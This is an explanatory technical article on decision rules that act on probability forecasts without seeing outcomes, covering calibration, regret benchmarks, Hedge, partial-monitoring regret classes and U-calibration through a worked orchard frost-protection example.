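# Online decision rules that see only forecasts: benchmarks, calibration, and failure under adversarial or drifting input

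## What does it mean to decide from forecasts without seeing outcomes?

An online decision rule chooses actions one at a time, using only the information that has arrived so far. Many such rules use probability forecasts. For example, a grower covers the orchard when the forecast chance of frost is high enough, and a lender turns down an applicant when the forecast chance of default is high enough. Often the person who acts never learns whether the forecast event happened, or learns it years too late. The theory of deciding from forecasts alone is about how to judge a rule without seeing outcomes, and whether the rule can improve when its only experience is more forecasts.

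The theory grew out of older work on forecasters. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent (they obey the laws of probability) and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must expect the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that a forecaster who can randomise can make the two converge on any sequence of events, while one who cannot randomise will fail on some sequence. In both results the forecaster sees the outcomes, but the person acting on the forecasts may not, and this causes most of the difficulty.

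### The repeated decision

The decision repeats over T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round, the decision maker receives a forecast p, the stated probability that some event will happen, and then picks an action, perhaps at random. The outcome is 1 if the event then happens and 0 if it doesn't. The action and outcome determine the payoff. When several forecasters report at once, the decision maker receives a list of probabilities, called a forecast profile, instead of a single p. A decision rule turns the forecasts received so far into an action.

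Guo, Li and Mu (2026) distinguish two kinds of feedback in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*. Under outcome feedback, which they call state feedback, the decision maker learns the outcome after each action. Under forecast-only feedback, the decision maker never sees outcomes or payoffs. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.3 on each of 100 days. The event could happen on 30 of those days or on only 5. With outcome feedback, the decision maker can tell these cases apart within a few weeks. With forecast-only feedback, the history is identical in both cases, so any rule must behave the same way in both.

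### Why outcomes stay hidden

Guo and colleagues consider outcomes that are "delayed, unavailable, or not directly attributable to individual decisions". This list could also include outcomes that the action itself prevents.

In the simplest case, outcomes arrive late. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, includes questions that resolve anywhere from 7 days to 10 years ahead. Someone who acted every week on a ten-year question would make more than 500 decisions before learning the answer. Late outcomes can also be lost permanently. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) studies data with a fixed observation window, as in fraud detection or clinical prediction, where an outcome that has not arrived when the window closes never enters the data. Gaikwad points out that a missing outcome still gives some information, since a customer who has not bought by day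 7 is less likely to buy at all.

Other outcomes are never recorded, usually because an earlier decision made it impossible to observe them. A bank does not observe whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, and a defendant held in jail until trial cannot fail to appear for it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses both cases, which are examples of what researchers call the selective labels problem. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, for decades. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts how estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors establish who has the disease only among patients they selected for a definitive test. Outcomes can be missing for most of a dataset. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations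 of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57 percent), treatment decisions such as withdrawing life support made it impossible to know whether the patient would otherwise have recovered.

An outcome can also be visible but of little use because it can't be attributed to a single decision. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) models a booking business in which each day's cash receipts combine revenue from that day's decision with changes and cancellations to orders taken up to 14 days earlier. Similarly, Liu and colleagues note that courts often adopt risk-assessment tools alongside other reforms, which makes it hard to tell how much of a fall in the jail population is due to the tool.

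Finally, acting on a forecast can prevent the event it predicts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this worry forward to modern cases such as traffic predictions, which can prove wrong because drivers avoid the predicted jam. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives a hospital example, in which a forecast of readmission triggers care that prevents it. If the patient stays well, the record doesn't show whether the forecast was a false alarm or the care worked.

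### The simplest trigger

The simplest useful example comes from meteorology, where users of forecasts have long weighed the cost of protection against the loss they would suffer without it. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) applies the ratio of the two to early warnings of extreme hazards.

Let protection cost C = 10 each time, and let an event that strikes without protection cost L = 100. Protection prevents the whole loss. It does not prevent the event: a cover keeps frost off the blossom, but the night is just as cold. (Where protection does remove the event, one has to read the forecast as the chance of the event without protection, and on protected rounds no record can confirm it.)

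At a forecast of p, going unprotected has an expected cost of 100p, while protecting always costs 10. The best response is the action with the highest expected payoff if the forecast is taken as true. In this case, the decision maker should protect when p exceeds C/L = 0.1. At a forecast of 0.3, going unprotected has an expected cost of 30, so the decision maker protects. At 0.04, the expected cost is only 4, so the decision maker does not protect. At exactly 0.1, the two actions have the same expected cost. A trigger is a preset level of forecast risk that calls for action, such as the 0.1 here.

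Taking forecasts as true makes sense only if they are reliable. The usual minimum standard is calibration, which means that the event occurs in a fraction p of the rounds with forecast p. Dawid's version requires this in the long run. Calibration error is the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. If it rained on 24 of 100 days with a 30 percent forecast, the error at that forecast would be 0.06.

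A calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. Dawid's example is a forecaster who announces the long-term frequency of rain every day. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters over six days, with rain every other day. One alternates between forecasts of 100 percent and 0 percent and is always right, while the other forecasts 50 percent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. With the trigger at 0.1, someone who follows the first forecaster protects on three days and pays 30, while someone who follows the second protects on all six and pays 60.

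### Computing the cost without the outcomes

If the forecasts are exactly calibrated, someone who never sees outcomes can still calculate the decision rule's total loss from the forecasts alone.

| Forecast | Rounds | Events, if calibrated | Cost without protection | Cost with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 600 | 12 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 15 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

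If the forecasts are exactly calibrated, the events column can be calculated from them without observing any outcomes. For example, 300 rounds with a forecast of 0.05 contain 15 events. The trigger leaves the rounds at 0.02 and 0.05 unprotected and protects the rest, for a total cost of 1,200 + 1,500 + 1,000 = 3,700. In general, a round with forecast p adds the smaller of 10 and 100p to the total. This total is the expected cost if one takes every forecast as true, and under exact calibration it is also the actual cost over the horizon.

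The usual method needs the outcomes. CAWCR, the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research, calculates the mean expense of a forecast system by counting hits, false alarms and misses, charging C for each hit or false alarm and L for each miss. In the example, the protected rounds contain 40 hits and 60 false alarms, and the unprotected rounds contain 27 misses, so the total is 400 + 600 + 2,700 = 3,700, as before. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) proves a more general result of the same kind. If forecast errors average out in the right way, then for a large class of loss functions one can calculate the total as though each outcome were drawn at random with the forecast as its probability.

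The shortcut works only if the action depends on the current forecast alone. If the decision maker had protected on every second round at 0.05, the 15 events might all have fallen on the unprotected rounds, or none of them, so the loss on those rounds could be anything from 0 to 1,500. Calibration over the horizon also doesn't constrain when events occur, so those 15 could all arrive in the first fortnight. Small calibration errors also add up. If the true frequency at each forecast can differ from it by up to 0.01, the loss over the 900 unprotected rounds could be as much as 900 above or below the computed 2,700.

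### Benchmarks and regret

Whether 3,700 is a good result depends on what we compare it with. The benchmark is the payoff we compare a rule's payoff with, and regret is the benchmark minus the rule's payoff. If we measure costs instead of payoffs, regret is the rule's cost minus the benchmark cost.

An overcautious rule that protects whenever the forecast exceeds 0.04 costs 1,200 + 3,000 + 1,000 = 5,200 on the 1,000 rounds above. A common benchmark, which Perdomo and Recht use to define regret, is the best fixed action in hindsight. In the example that action is never protecting, which costs 6,700, so the overcautious rule has a regret of minus 1,500 and looks excellent. Against the best rule that assigns an action to each forecast, which is the trigger at 0.1, its regret is plus 1,500. The trigger's advantage does not depend on the numbers chosen here. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025),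 in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, restate the standard result that, with fully calibrated forecasts, no other map from forecasts to actions does better than best response.

Theorists mostly care about how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. The cautious rule loses 1.5 per round to the trigger for as long as the mix of forecasts stays the same. A rule whose regret grew as 50 times the square root of T would start out no better, with regret of about 1,580 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 1,500 for the cautious rule. After a million rounds, its regret would be 50,000, or only 0.05 per round. Regret that grows more slowly than T is called sublinear or vanishing. Choosing a benchmark is harder with several calibrated forecasters. Guo and colleagues propose a robust max-min benchmark, which is the highest payoff that a decision maker can guarantee against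 every outcome pattern consistent with the forecasters' calibration.

### Fixed, drifting and adversarial forecasts

So far we have assumed that the full list of forecasts is known from the start. If a rule has to learn as it goes, its guarantees differ sharply depending on how we assume the forecasts arrive.

The most favorable assumption for the decision maker is that each round's forecast is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. For example, the forecast might be 0.02 with 60 percent probability, 0.05 with 30 percent and 0.4 with 10 percent. After a few hundred rounds, the decision maker knows these probabilities fairly well without having seen any outcomes. Guo and colleagues assume that forecast profiles are drawn this way and place no restriction on outcomes beyond calibration.

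Fybish and Susnjak define drift as any change over time in the process that generates the data. They separate outside causes, such as an ageing population, from changes that people bring about by using the model. The effect of drift on the trigger depends heavily on what changes. If forecasts of 0.4 became twice as common at the expense of forecasts of 0.02, the expected cost per round would rise from 3.7 to 4.5, and the decision maker could calculate the rise from the forecasts. If instead the event began to occur in 15 percent of the rounds with a forecast of 0.05, protecting would become the right action in those rounds, but the decision maker could not tell this from the forecasts.

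A sequence is adversarial when we assume nothing about it, so a guarantee has to hold in the worst case, whether or not there is an actual opponent. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes an agent who sees each forecast and then makes the event happen if and only if the forecast is below 50 percent. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points. If the agent has to move without seeing the forecast, a forecaster can guarantee calibration.

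With one exactly calibrated forecaster, an adversarial order of arrival does not change the trigger's total of 3,700, which depends only on how many times each forecast occurs. Order starts to matter when the decision maker must work out, from the forecasts so far, what a combination of several forecasts implies. Guo and colleagues construct a pair of sequences such that no rule can work this out in time on both.

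## Why do standard no-regret methods fail when outcomes are hidden?

Someone who sees outcomes can do well over many rounds even if the forecasts are poor. Researchers in online learning, the study of repeated decisions without assumptions about how the data arise, have built rules whose regret is sublinear on every sequence of outcomes. James Hannan designed the first in the 1950s, and Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published the best known, Hedge, in 1997. These rules learn from how well past actions did and how well other actions would have done. Someone who sees only forecasts lacks this information, and no algorithm can make up for its absence.

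### How Hedge works

Hedge gives each action a weight, starting at 1, and in each round picks an action with probability proportional to its weight. Once the outcome arrives, the decision maker calculates the payoff each action would have given, including those not chosen, and multiplies each action's weight by exp(η × its payoff), where the learning rate η is a small positive number. An action's weight is therefore exp(η × its total past payoff), so Hedge is more likely to pick actions with higher totals.

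For the grower in the earlier example, protecting the orchard has a payoff of −0.1 every night, measured as a fraction of the loss from an unprotected frost. Leaving it unprotected has a payoff of 0 on a mild night and −1 on a frosty one. With η = 0.5, both actions start with a probability of 0.5. After a mild night, the weight on protecting is 0.951 and the weight on not protecting is still 1, so the probability of protecting falls to 0.488. If frost comes on the second night, the weights become 0.905 and 0.607, and the probability of protecting rises to 0.599. One frost cancels nine mild nights, so the two weights stay level if frost comes on one night in ten. This matches the earlier trigger of 0.1, but here it is learned from outcomes instead of calculated from a forecast.

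Tracking the sum of Hedge's weights shows why its regret is small. With d actions and payoffs between −U and U, the sum starts at d. Each round multiplies it by the average multiplier under Hedge's probabilities, which is at most exp(η × Hedge's expected payoff + 2η²U²). After T rounds, the sum is at least the best action's weight, exp(η × the best total payoff). Taking logarithms and dividing by η shows that the best action's total exceeds Hedge's by at most log(d)/η + 2ηU²T.

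The first term is large when η is too small, because Hedge shifts weight away from bad actions slowly, and the second is large when η is too large, because single rounds change the weights too much. With η proportional to 1/√T, both terms grow as √T. No rule can beat that growth in general. In *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011) point to games with full feedback in which every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order √(T log d).

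### One copy of Hedge per forecast profile

In this form Hedge ignores the forecasts and competes only with the best fixed action, which was a weak benchmark in the orchard example. Guo and colleagues strengthen the benchmark by running a separate copy of Hedge for each forecast profile. When a profile appears, its copy chooses the action, and only that copy updates its weights afterwards. The benchmark becomes the best map from profiles to actions in hindsight.

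The bound follows from the one above. If a profile appears in n rounds, its copy has regret of at most log(d)/η + 2ηU²n. Summing over the m profiles gives a total regret of at most m log(d)/η + 2ηU²T, since the round counts add up to T. Setting η = (1/U)√(m log(d)/(2T)) makes the two terms equal, and the total is at most 2U√(2m log(d) T).

This holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes. The forecasts don't have to be calibrated, because each copy treats its profile only as a label and learns from the outcomes what that label implies. Guo and colleagues leave open whether calibration could tighten the bound.

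The drawback is that this takes many rounds. With the orchard's three possible forecasts, two actions and losses of up to 100, the bound after 1,000 rounds is about 12,900, which is more than the total loss from protecting every night. After a million rounds it is about 0.41 per round, which is small compared with the trigger's own loss of 3.7. Adding forecasters slows learning further because it multiplies the number of profiles. Five forecasters who each round to the nearest 10 percent can produce 161,051 different profiles, and the copy for each profile has to learn from scratch.

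The decision maker doesn't need to see the full outcome. EXP3, a relative of Hedge, uses only the payoff of the chosen action and divides it by the probability of having chosen that action. This gives more weight to payoffs from rarely chosen actions, which makes the estimates right on average. Guo and colleagues note that running one copy of EXP3 per profile still gives regret of order √T.

### The step that needs the outcome

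With forecast-only feedback, the procedure fails at the update step. In the example, the multiplier for leaving the orchard unprotected is 1 after a mild night and 0.607 after a frost, and the grower doesn't know which to use. If the grower skips the update, the weights stay at 1 and the rule keeps choosing between the two actions with equal probability.

Replacing the hidden outcome with the forecast lets Hedge update its weights, but does not solve the problem. At a forecast of p, leaving the orchard unprotected has an expected payoff of −p, so Hedge multiplies that action's weight by exp(−ηp). In the copy of Hedge that handles a forecast of 0.4, the weights then shift gradually towards protecting, which best response would have chosen in the first round without any learning. The modified rule also cannot detect wrong forecasts, because forecasts are its only evidence. And if one forecaster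 says 0.05 and another says 0.4 on the same night, the rule has no single number to use in place of the outcome.

### Two worlds that look the same

Hedge is not the only method with this problem. In one example game, the decision maker picks 0 or 1, earns a payoff of 1 for matching the outcome and 0 otherwise, and observes nothing. There are two possible worlds, one where every outcome is 0 and one where every outcome is 1.

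Let q be the probability that a rule picks action 1 in a given round, averaged over its earlier random choices. It may change from round to round, but it depends only on what the decision maker has seen, so it is the same in both worlds. In the world of 1s, the best fixed action earns 1 in that round and the rule earns q on average, which adds 1 − q to the regret. In the world of 0s, the round adds q. These amounts sum to 1 in every round, so the two regrets sum to T, and at least one is T/2 or more.

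Tossing a fair coin in every round gives a regret of exactly T/2 in both worlds, so the bound can't be improved. A decision maker who saw the outcomes and knew that one of these two worlds was real could tell which one after a single round.

The same conclusion holds when the costs are unequal. Suppose frost comes either every night or never, and the grower protects with probability q. If frost never comes, the best fixed action costs nothing and the expected regret is 10q per night. If it always comes, the best fixed action costs 10 per night and the expected regret is 90(1 − q). Choosing q = 0.9 minimizes the worst-case regret, but the grower still expects a regret of 9 per night in both cases, however many nights pass.

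Forecasts don't help if they are the same in both worlds and don't have to bear any relation to the outcomes. Calibration requires such a relation, so if a calibrated forecaster said 0.5 every night, neither world could occur. Even with calibration, regret is at least T/6 on one of the two adversarial forecast sequences that Guo and colleagues construct.

### Four degrees of difficulty

Partial monitoring is the theory of the many decisions that fall between seeing every outcome and seeing none. A game consists of two tables, both known to the decision maker, which give the loss and the signal for each action and outcome. The decision maker sees the signal, but not the loss unless the signal reveals it. Regret is again the difference in loss between the decision maker's actions and the best fixed action in hindsight, on the worst possible sequence of outcomes.

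Antos and colleagues sorted almost all games with two outcomes into four classes by how fast regret grows. Several groups extended the result, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed the classification for every game with finitely many actions and outcomes. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret in these games grows at only four rates.

| Class | Regret over T rounds | Condition | Example |
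|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One action is best whatever happens | Frost protection that costs nothing |
| Easy | order T^(1/2) | Locally observable | Tasting apples before selling them |
| Hard | order T^(2/3) | Globally but not locally observable | Sorting email when checking a label is expensive |
| Hopeless | order T | Not globally observable | Matching an outcome that nobody reveals |

Over a million rounds, and leaving constants aside, the middle two rates come to 1,000 and 10,000.

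The two conditions concern whether the decision maker can use the signals to compare neighbouring actions. Two actions are neighbours if they tie for best at some mix of outcomes and each is better on its own side of the tie. A game is globally observable if, for every pair of neighbours, the decision maker can estimate the difference in their losses by combining signals from any actions, however large the losses from those actions. It is locally observable if the decision maker can do this using only signals from the two neighbours and any other actions that tie with them.

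Apple tasting, an example from Antos and colleagues, is easy because one of its two actions reveals the outcome. Tasting an apple shows whether it is rotten but wastes a healthy one, while selling it shows nothing and costs the orchard if the apple is rotten.

In an example from Lattimore and Szepesvári, the problem's regret class depends on a single loss value, c. A filter labels each email "spam" or "not spam", and a mistake incurs a loss of 1. The filter can also answer "don't know" for a loss of c. Only that answer reveals the true label. The average loss from always guessing "spam" is the share of legitimate mail, and from always guessing "not spam" it is the share of spam. At c = 0.2, "don't know" is therefore the best answer whenever spam makes up between 20 and 80 percent of the mail. This range lies between the ranges where each guess is best, so every pair of neighbouring actions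 includes one that reveals the label, and regret grows as T^(1/2).

At c = 0.6, "don't know" is never the best answer. The two guesses are now neighbours, neither reveals anything, and looking at a true label always adds more loss than guessing would. A rough calculation explains the exponent of 2/3. Looking k times adds loss proportional to k and leaves an error of about 1/√k in the estimated share of spam. Acting on that estimate for T rounds can add a loss of about T/√k. The two losses balance when k is about T^(2/3).

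Removing "don't know" leaves the matching game from the proof above, which Lattimore and Szepesvári use as their example of a hopeless game. Every action returns the same signal under every outcome, so no combination of signals can show which action is better. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) explain in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* that every hopeless game contains at least two actions that are each best in some circumstances and that the decision maker can't tell apart. Any decision with fully hidden outcomes belongs in this class, unless one action is best whatever happens.

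### A benchmark that fits the signals

Linear regret in a hopeless game is due to the benchmark as much as to the decision rule. The best fixed action can't be identified without seeing the outcomes, so regret against it is a poor measure of how well the decision maker used the available information. In 1999 the economist Aldo Rustichini proposed a fairer definition of regret. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, the two definitions agree for trivial, easy and hard games and differ only for hopeless ones, where Rustichini's uses a target that the decision maker can reach.

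*Internal Regret with Partial Monitoring* (Perchet, 2018) restates the definition of regret. Each action or random mix of actions has a worst expected payoff over all the outcome distributions that could have produced the signals' distribution over the whole horizon. The benchmark is the highest of these worst payoffs, which is what someone who knew the signal distribution in advance could have guaranteed with one fixed mix. A rule has no regret in this sense if its long-run average payoff is at least the benchmark.

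Suppose frost occurs only on clear nights, and the grower can see each morning whether the night was clear but never learns whether there was frost. If 6 percent of nights are clear, frost occurs on at most 6 percent of nights. Leaving the orchard unprotected then costs at most 6 per night on average, against 10 for protecting it, so the benchmark is 6. If 30 percent of nights are clear, leaving it unprotected could cost as much as 30 per night, so the benchmark is 10, the cost of protecting. There may have been no frost at all that season, in which case never protecting would have cost nothing, but the grower could not have determined this from what they saw.

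### Predicting the signals

A decision maker can reach this benchmark even without knowing the signal distribution at the start. Perchet (2018), in *Calibration and Internal no-Regret with Partial Monitoring*, credits Rustichini with proving that suitable rules exist and Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz with constructing some explicitly. In the general case, the average regret of their algorithm shrinks as n^(−1/5), where n is the number of rounds. Perchet improves this to n^(−1/3) in *Internal Regret with Partial Monitoring*.

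The algorithm rests on a simple observation: anyone who could foresee the distribution of signals would only need to play the best response to it, and calibrated predictions turn out to be an adequate substitute for foresight. Before the first round, the decision maker divides the possible signal distributions into finitely many regions, so that a single mix of actions is the best response throughout each region. In the orchard there are two. Going unprotected is the best response if fewer than 10 percent of nights are clear, and protecting is the best response if more are. Each region gets a representative, say 0.05 and 0.15, chosen so that every share below 0.1 is closer to 0.05 and every share above it is closer to 0.15. (With more signals, a region can need several representatives and a weighted measure of distance.)

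In each round, a randomised forecasting procedure of the kind that Foster and Vohra introduced announces one of the representatives. The decision maker plays the matching response, sees the signal and passes it back to the procedure, without ever needing to see a payoff. Calibration here means that, over all the rounds with a given announcement, the average signal ends up closer to that representative than to any other, unless the announcement was rare. So if the procedure announces 0.15 on many nights, in the long run at least a tenth of those nights are clear, and protecting was the right response to them as a group.

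Perchet's guarantee therefore holds separately for each set of rounds in which the decision maker used the same mix, which is stronger than a guarantee about the overall average. Perchet's earlier construction divided the signal distributions with an arbitrary fine grid, which left a permanent error that depended on the grid's spacing, and a finer grid quickly became too large to handle. Using regions that follow the payoffs avoids this error.

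The rate of n^(−1/3) comes from games in which the signal depends on the action, as in the spam example, so the decision maker has to estimate what the other actions would have shown. Perchet's algorithm chooses an action at random with some small probability γ and, as in EXP3, divides each observation by its probability. The random choices add about γ to the regret per round and leave an estimation error of about 1/√(γn). The two are equal when γ is n^(−1/3), which gives total regret of order n^(2/3), as in the hard class. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in general, because in one game where requesting a label adds to the loss, every strategy has average regret above n^(−1/3)/7 on some sequence. If the signals don't depend on the action, as with the clear nights, the random choices are unnecessary and Perchet's rate improves to n^(−1/2).

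### When there is no signal

Now suppose the grower can't see the sky either and gets the same empty signal every night. Every distribution of outcomes is consistent with that signal, so the worst payoff of a mix is its worst over all possible outcomes. Rustichini's benchmark then falls to the highest payoff that a mix can guarantee, which the grower could have calculated before the first round.

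Perchet's example is a matching game "in the dark", where a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores −1. A player who always chooses the same action could lose every round, and only a fair coin guarantees an average of 0. With the proof's payoffs of 1 and 0, the coin guarantees a total of T/2. If every outcome is 1, a player who tosses the coin has a regret of T/2 against the best fixed action but none against Rustichini's benchmark. For the grower, the benchmark is a cost of 10 per night, and protecting every night meets it. Perchet's algorithm has nothing left to predict, so it makes the same choice every night.

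In the earlier example, the trigger at 0.1 cost 3.7 per round. The saving of 6.3 depends entirely on the forecasts being calibrated. If they were not, frost could strike on all 600 nights with a forecast of 0.02, and leaving the orchard unprotected on those nights would be disastrous.

Treating the forecasts themselves as signals does not remove the need for the assumption. In partial monitoring, the decision maker has to know how likely each signal is under each outcome, and the grower doesn't know how often the forecaster says 0.4 before a frosty night or before a mild one. Without that information, a forecast of 0.4 can't rule out either of the two worlds in the proof.

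Restricting the values an unknown quantity can take may help a learner avoid linear regret, even if the feedback stays the same. Kirschner and colleagues give an example with two actions and a constant signal. The first action has reward 1 under either outcome, and the second has reward 0. If the unknown quantity is a probability distribution over the outcomes, the first action is always best and the game is trivial. If negative weights on the outcomes are also allowed, the second action can be better, and every learner has linear regret in at least one case.

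Calibration is a limit of this kind, and adding it to Rustichini's worst-case reasoning gives the robust max-min benchmark of Guo and colleagues.

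## What does calibration guarantee to someone who acts on a forecast?

If a single forecaster is exactly calibrated, no map from forecasts to actions does better than best-responding to each forecast, even for someone who never sees an outcome. This is a standard result with a short proof. The guarantee weakens gradually as calibration error grows, and a simple trigger needs much less than full calibration.

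### Why best response can't be beaten

Take all the rounds with a forecast of p, and suppose there are n of them. If the forecasts are exactly calibrated, the event occurs in pn of these rounds and fails to occur in the other (1 − p)n. Let u(a, 1) be the payoff of action a when the event occurs and u(a, 0) its payoff otherwise. Someone who takes action a in all n rounds earns

n × [p u(a, 1) + (1 − p) u(a, 0)].

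The bracket is the expected payoff of action a if the forecast is true, and the best response is by definition the action that maximizes it, so no other action earns more on these rounds. The same holds for every other forecast, and summing over the groups completes the proof.

The orchard example has three forecasts and two actions, so there are eight possible maps from forecasts to actions. The trigger at 0.1 costs the least, at 3,700, and the overcautious rule from earlier is second, at 5,200. Mixing actions at random doesn't help, because a mixture's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the maps it combines. The proof doesn't cover rules that use other information, so a grower who also looks at the sky may beat the trigger.

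The converse also holds. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, credit Foster and Vohra with showing that forecasts are calibrated if and only if best response leaves no user with swap regret, whatever the user's payoffs. Swap regret is the most a user could have gained by replacing each action, every time they took it, with another. For example, if frost came on 15 percent of the nights with a forecast of 0.05, anyone with a trigger between 0.05 and 0.15 would make the wrong choice on those nights.

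### How calibration error becomes regret

Suppose the event occurs in a share q of the rounds with forecast p. If p and q lie on the same side of the grower's trigger of 0.1, the best response to both is the same, so the error causes no regret. If they lie on opposite sides, the regret per round is 100 × |q − 0.1|, which is at most 100 × |p − q|. The grower's total regret is therefore at most 100 times the total calibration error.

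The grower does not protect on the 300 nights with a forecast of 0.05, which should bring 15 frosts. If they bring 27, the grower pays 1,200 more than the forecasts implied but has no regret, because the frosts cost 2,700 and protecting on those nights would have cost 3,000. If they bring 45, the frosts cost 4,500 and the regret is 1,500. A forecast error makes the action wrong only when the forecast and the actual frost rate are on opposite sides of the trigger.

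A similar bound holds for every decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. If the forecast is p and the actual frequency is q, the expected payoff of any fixed action differs by at most |p − q| between the two. A user who relies on p can therefore overestimate the payoff of the best response to p by at most |p − q|, and underestimate the payoff of the best response to q by at most the same amount. Acting on p thus loses at most 2|p − q| per round. Averaged over all rounds, regret is at most twice the calibration error. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) takes this bound from earlier work.

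The bound often overstates the loss. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance of rain on half the days and 60 percent on the rest, but it rains on 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second. The average calibration error is 0.2. Someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is 50 percent or more loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts wouldn't change any of their decisions. Someone who carries one at 30 percent or more does lose, because they carry it on the 40 percent days, when the true chance is 20 percent and they should leave it at home.

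Small forecast errors matter less to users who can adjust their action gradually. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that if a user's loss varies smoothly enough with the forecast, regret is at most a constant times the average squared error, so halving every error cuts the bound to a quarter. A trigger doesn't meet this smoothness condition, because the action changes abruptly at one forecast value.

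### Calibrated but uninformative

The proof compares rules that use the same forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the forecaster is good. In the orchard example, frost occurs on 67 of 1,000 nights. Three forecasters could all be perfectly calibrated on those nights and still leave the grower with very different costs.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Cost of best response |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.067 every night | 6,700 |
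| Three levels | 0.02, 0.05 or 0.40 | 3,700 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 or 1 | 670 |

The grower has no regret in any of the three cases. The base-rate forecaster lacks refinement, also called sharpness. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast quality, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. It splits exactly into a calibration part and a refinement part, and lower is better for both. All three forecasters have a calibration part of zero, but their refinement parts are 0.063, 0.050 and 0.

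Foster and Hart extend this split to all proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for reporting their true beliefs. A user's own payoffs define such a rule, so the split also applies to money. The grower's cost above perfect foresight equals the regret from miscalibration plus the cost of whatever the forecasts fail to distinguish. For the three-level forecaster, this excess is 3,030, and none of it is regret, so better calibration can't reduce it. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), more informative forecasts are harder to calibrate.

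A forecast's value also depends on who uses it. If protection cost 50 instead of 10, the trigger would be 0.5. None of the three forecast levels reaches 0.5, so this grower would never protect and would pay 6,700, the same as when using the base rate. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that calibrated forecasts can serve one user better than another even when both have the same lowest achievable expected loss.

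A miscalibrated forecast can be better to follow than a calibrated one. Hu and Wu's rain forecaster leads the umbrella carrier to the right choice on 80 percent of days, while a calibrated forecaster who gave 50 percent every day would do so on only half. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) studies such comparisons between any two forecasters, calibrated or not.

Calibration lets a user who doesn't see outcomes work out how informative the forecasts are. The three-level forecasts average 0.067. Because they are calibrated, this must be the base rate of frost, so the grower can calculate that the forecasts save 3,000 compared with knowing only the base rate.

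### One forecaster, many unknown users

A public forecaster rarely knows its users' payoffs, and a good Brier score does not guarantee that its forecasts serve them all well. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) give an example in *U-Calibration*. The event occurs in half of all rounds. The forecaster always announces 0 or 1 and is right in 80 percent of the rounds with the event and 80 percent of those without it. The resulting Brier score of 0.2 beats the 0.25 of someone who always forecasts 0.5.

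Their example user has a trigger at 0.1, like the grower, so the example applies to the orchard. Over 1,000 nights with 500 frosts, a grower who follows these forecasts spends 5,000 on protection for 500 nights and loses 10,000 to 100 frosts on the others. The total is 15,000, while protecting every night would have cost 10,000. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no other single bounded scoring rule avoids the problem.

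One proposed measure, U-calibration error, is the largest regret against the best fixed action that any user with bounded payoffs could have. Although there are infinitely many kinds of user, this error can be bounded by checking only those with a single trigger. As the forecast rises, a user's best response changes at certain values, and each change works like a trigger. Any user's regret is therefore a weighted sum of the regrets of single-trigger users, and the U-calibration error is at most twice the largest of those regrets.

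Low U-calibration error is a weaker guarantee than calibration. In another of Hu and Wu's examples, the forecast is 0.25 on half the rounds, when the event never occurs, and 0.75 on the other half, when it always occurs. Every user does at least as well as they would with a constant forecast of 0.5, so the U-calibration error is zero. Yet the grower, whose trigger is 0.1, protects every night and pays 10 each time. Protecting only when the forecast was 0.75 would have cost an average of 5 per night.

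Swap regret doesn't detect this waste either, because it lets the grower replace "protect" with "don't protect" only on all the nights at once, which would be far worse. In general, a user with two actions gains little from a swap-regret guarantee, because their swap regret is at most twice their regret against the best fixed action (or zero if that regret is negative). The difference between the two kinds of regret matters more for users with many actions.

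Foster and Hart use a finer regret, in which the user can choose a new action for each forecast, even where two forecasts led to the same action before. In this example it equals 5 per night. They show that this regret equals the forecasts' calibration error, measured with the scoring rule defined by the user's payoffs. In their illustration, the trigger is 0.5 and the event occurs in only 20 percent of the rounds with a forecast of 0.7. Swap regret can still be zero if the event is common enough in the other rounds with forecasts above the trigger.

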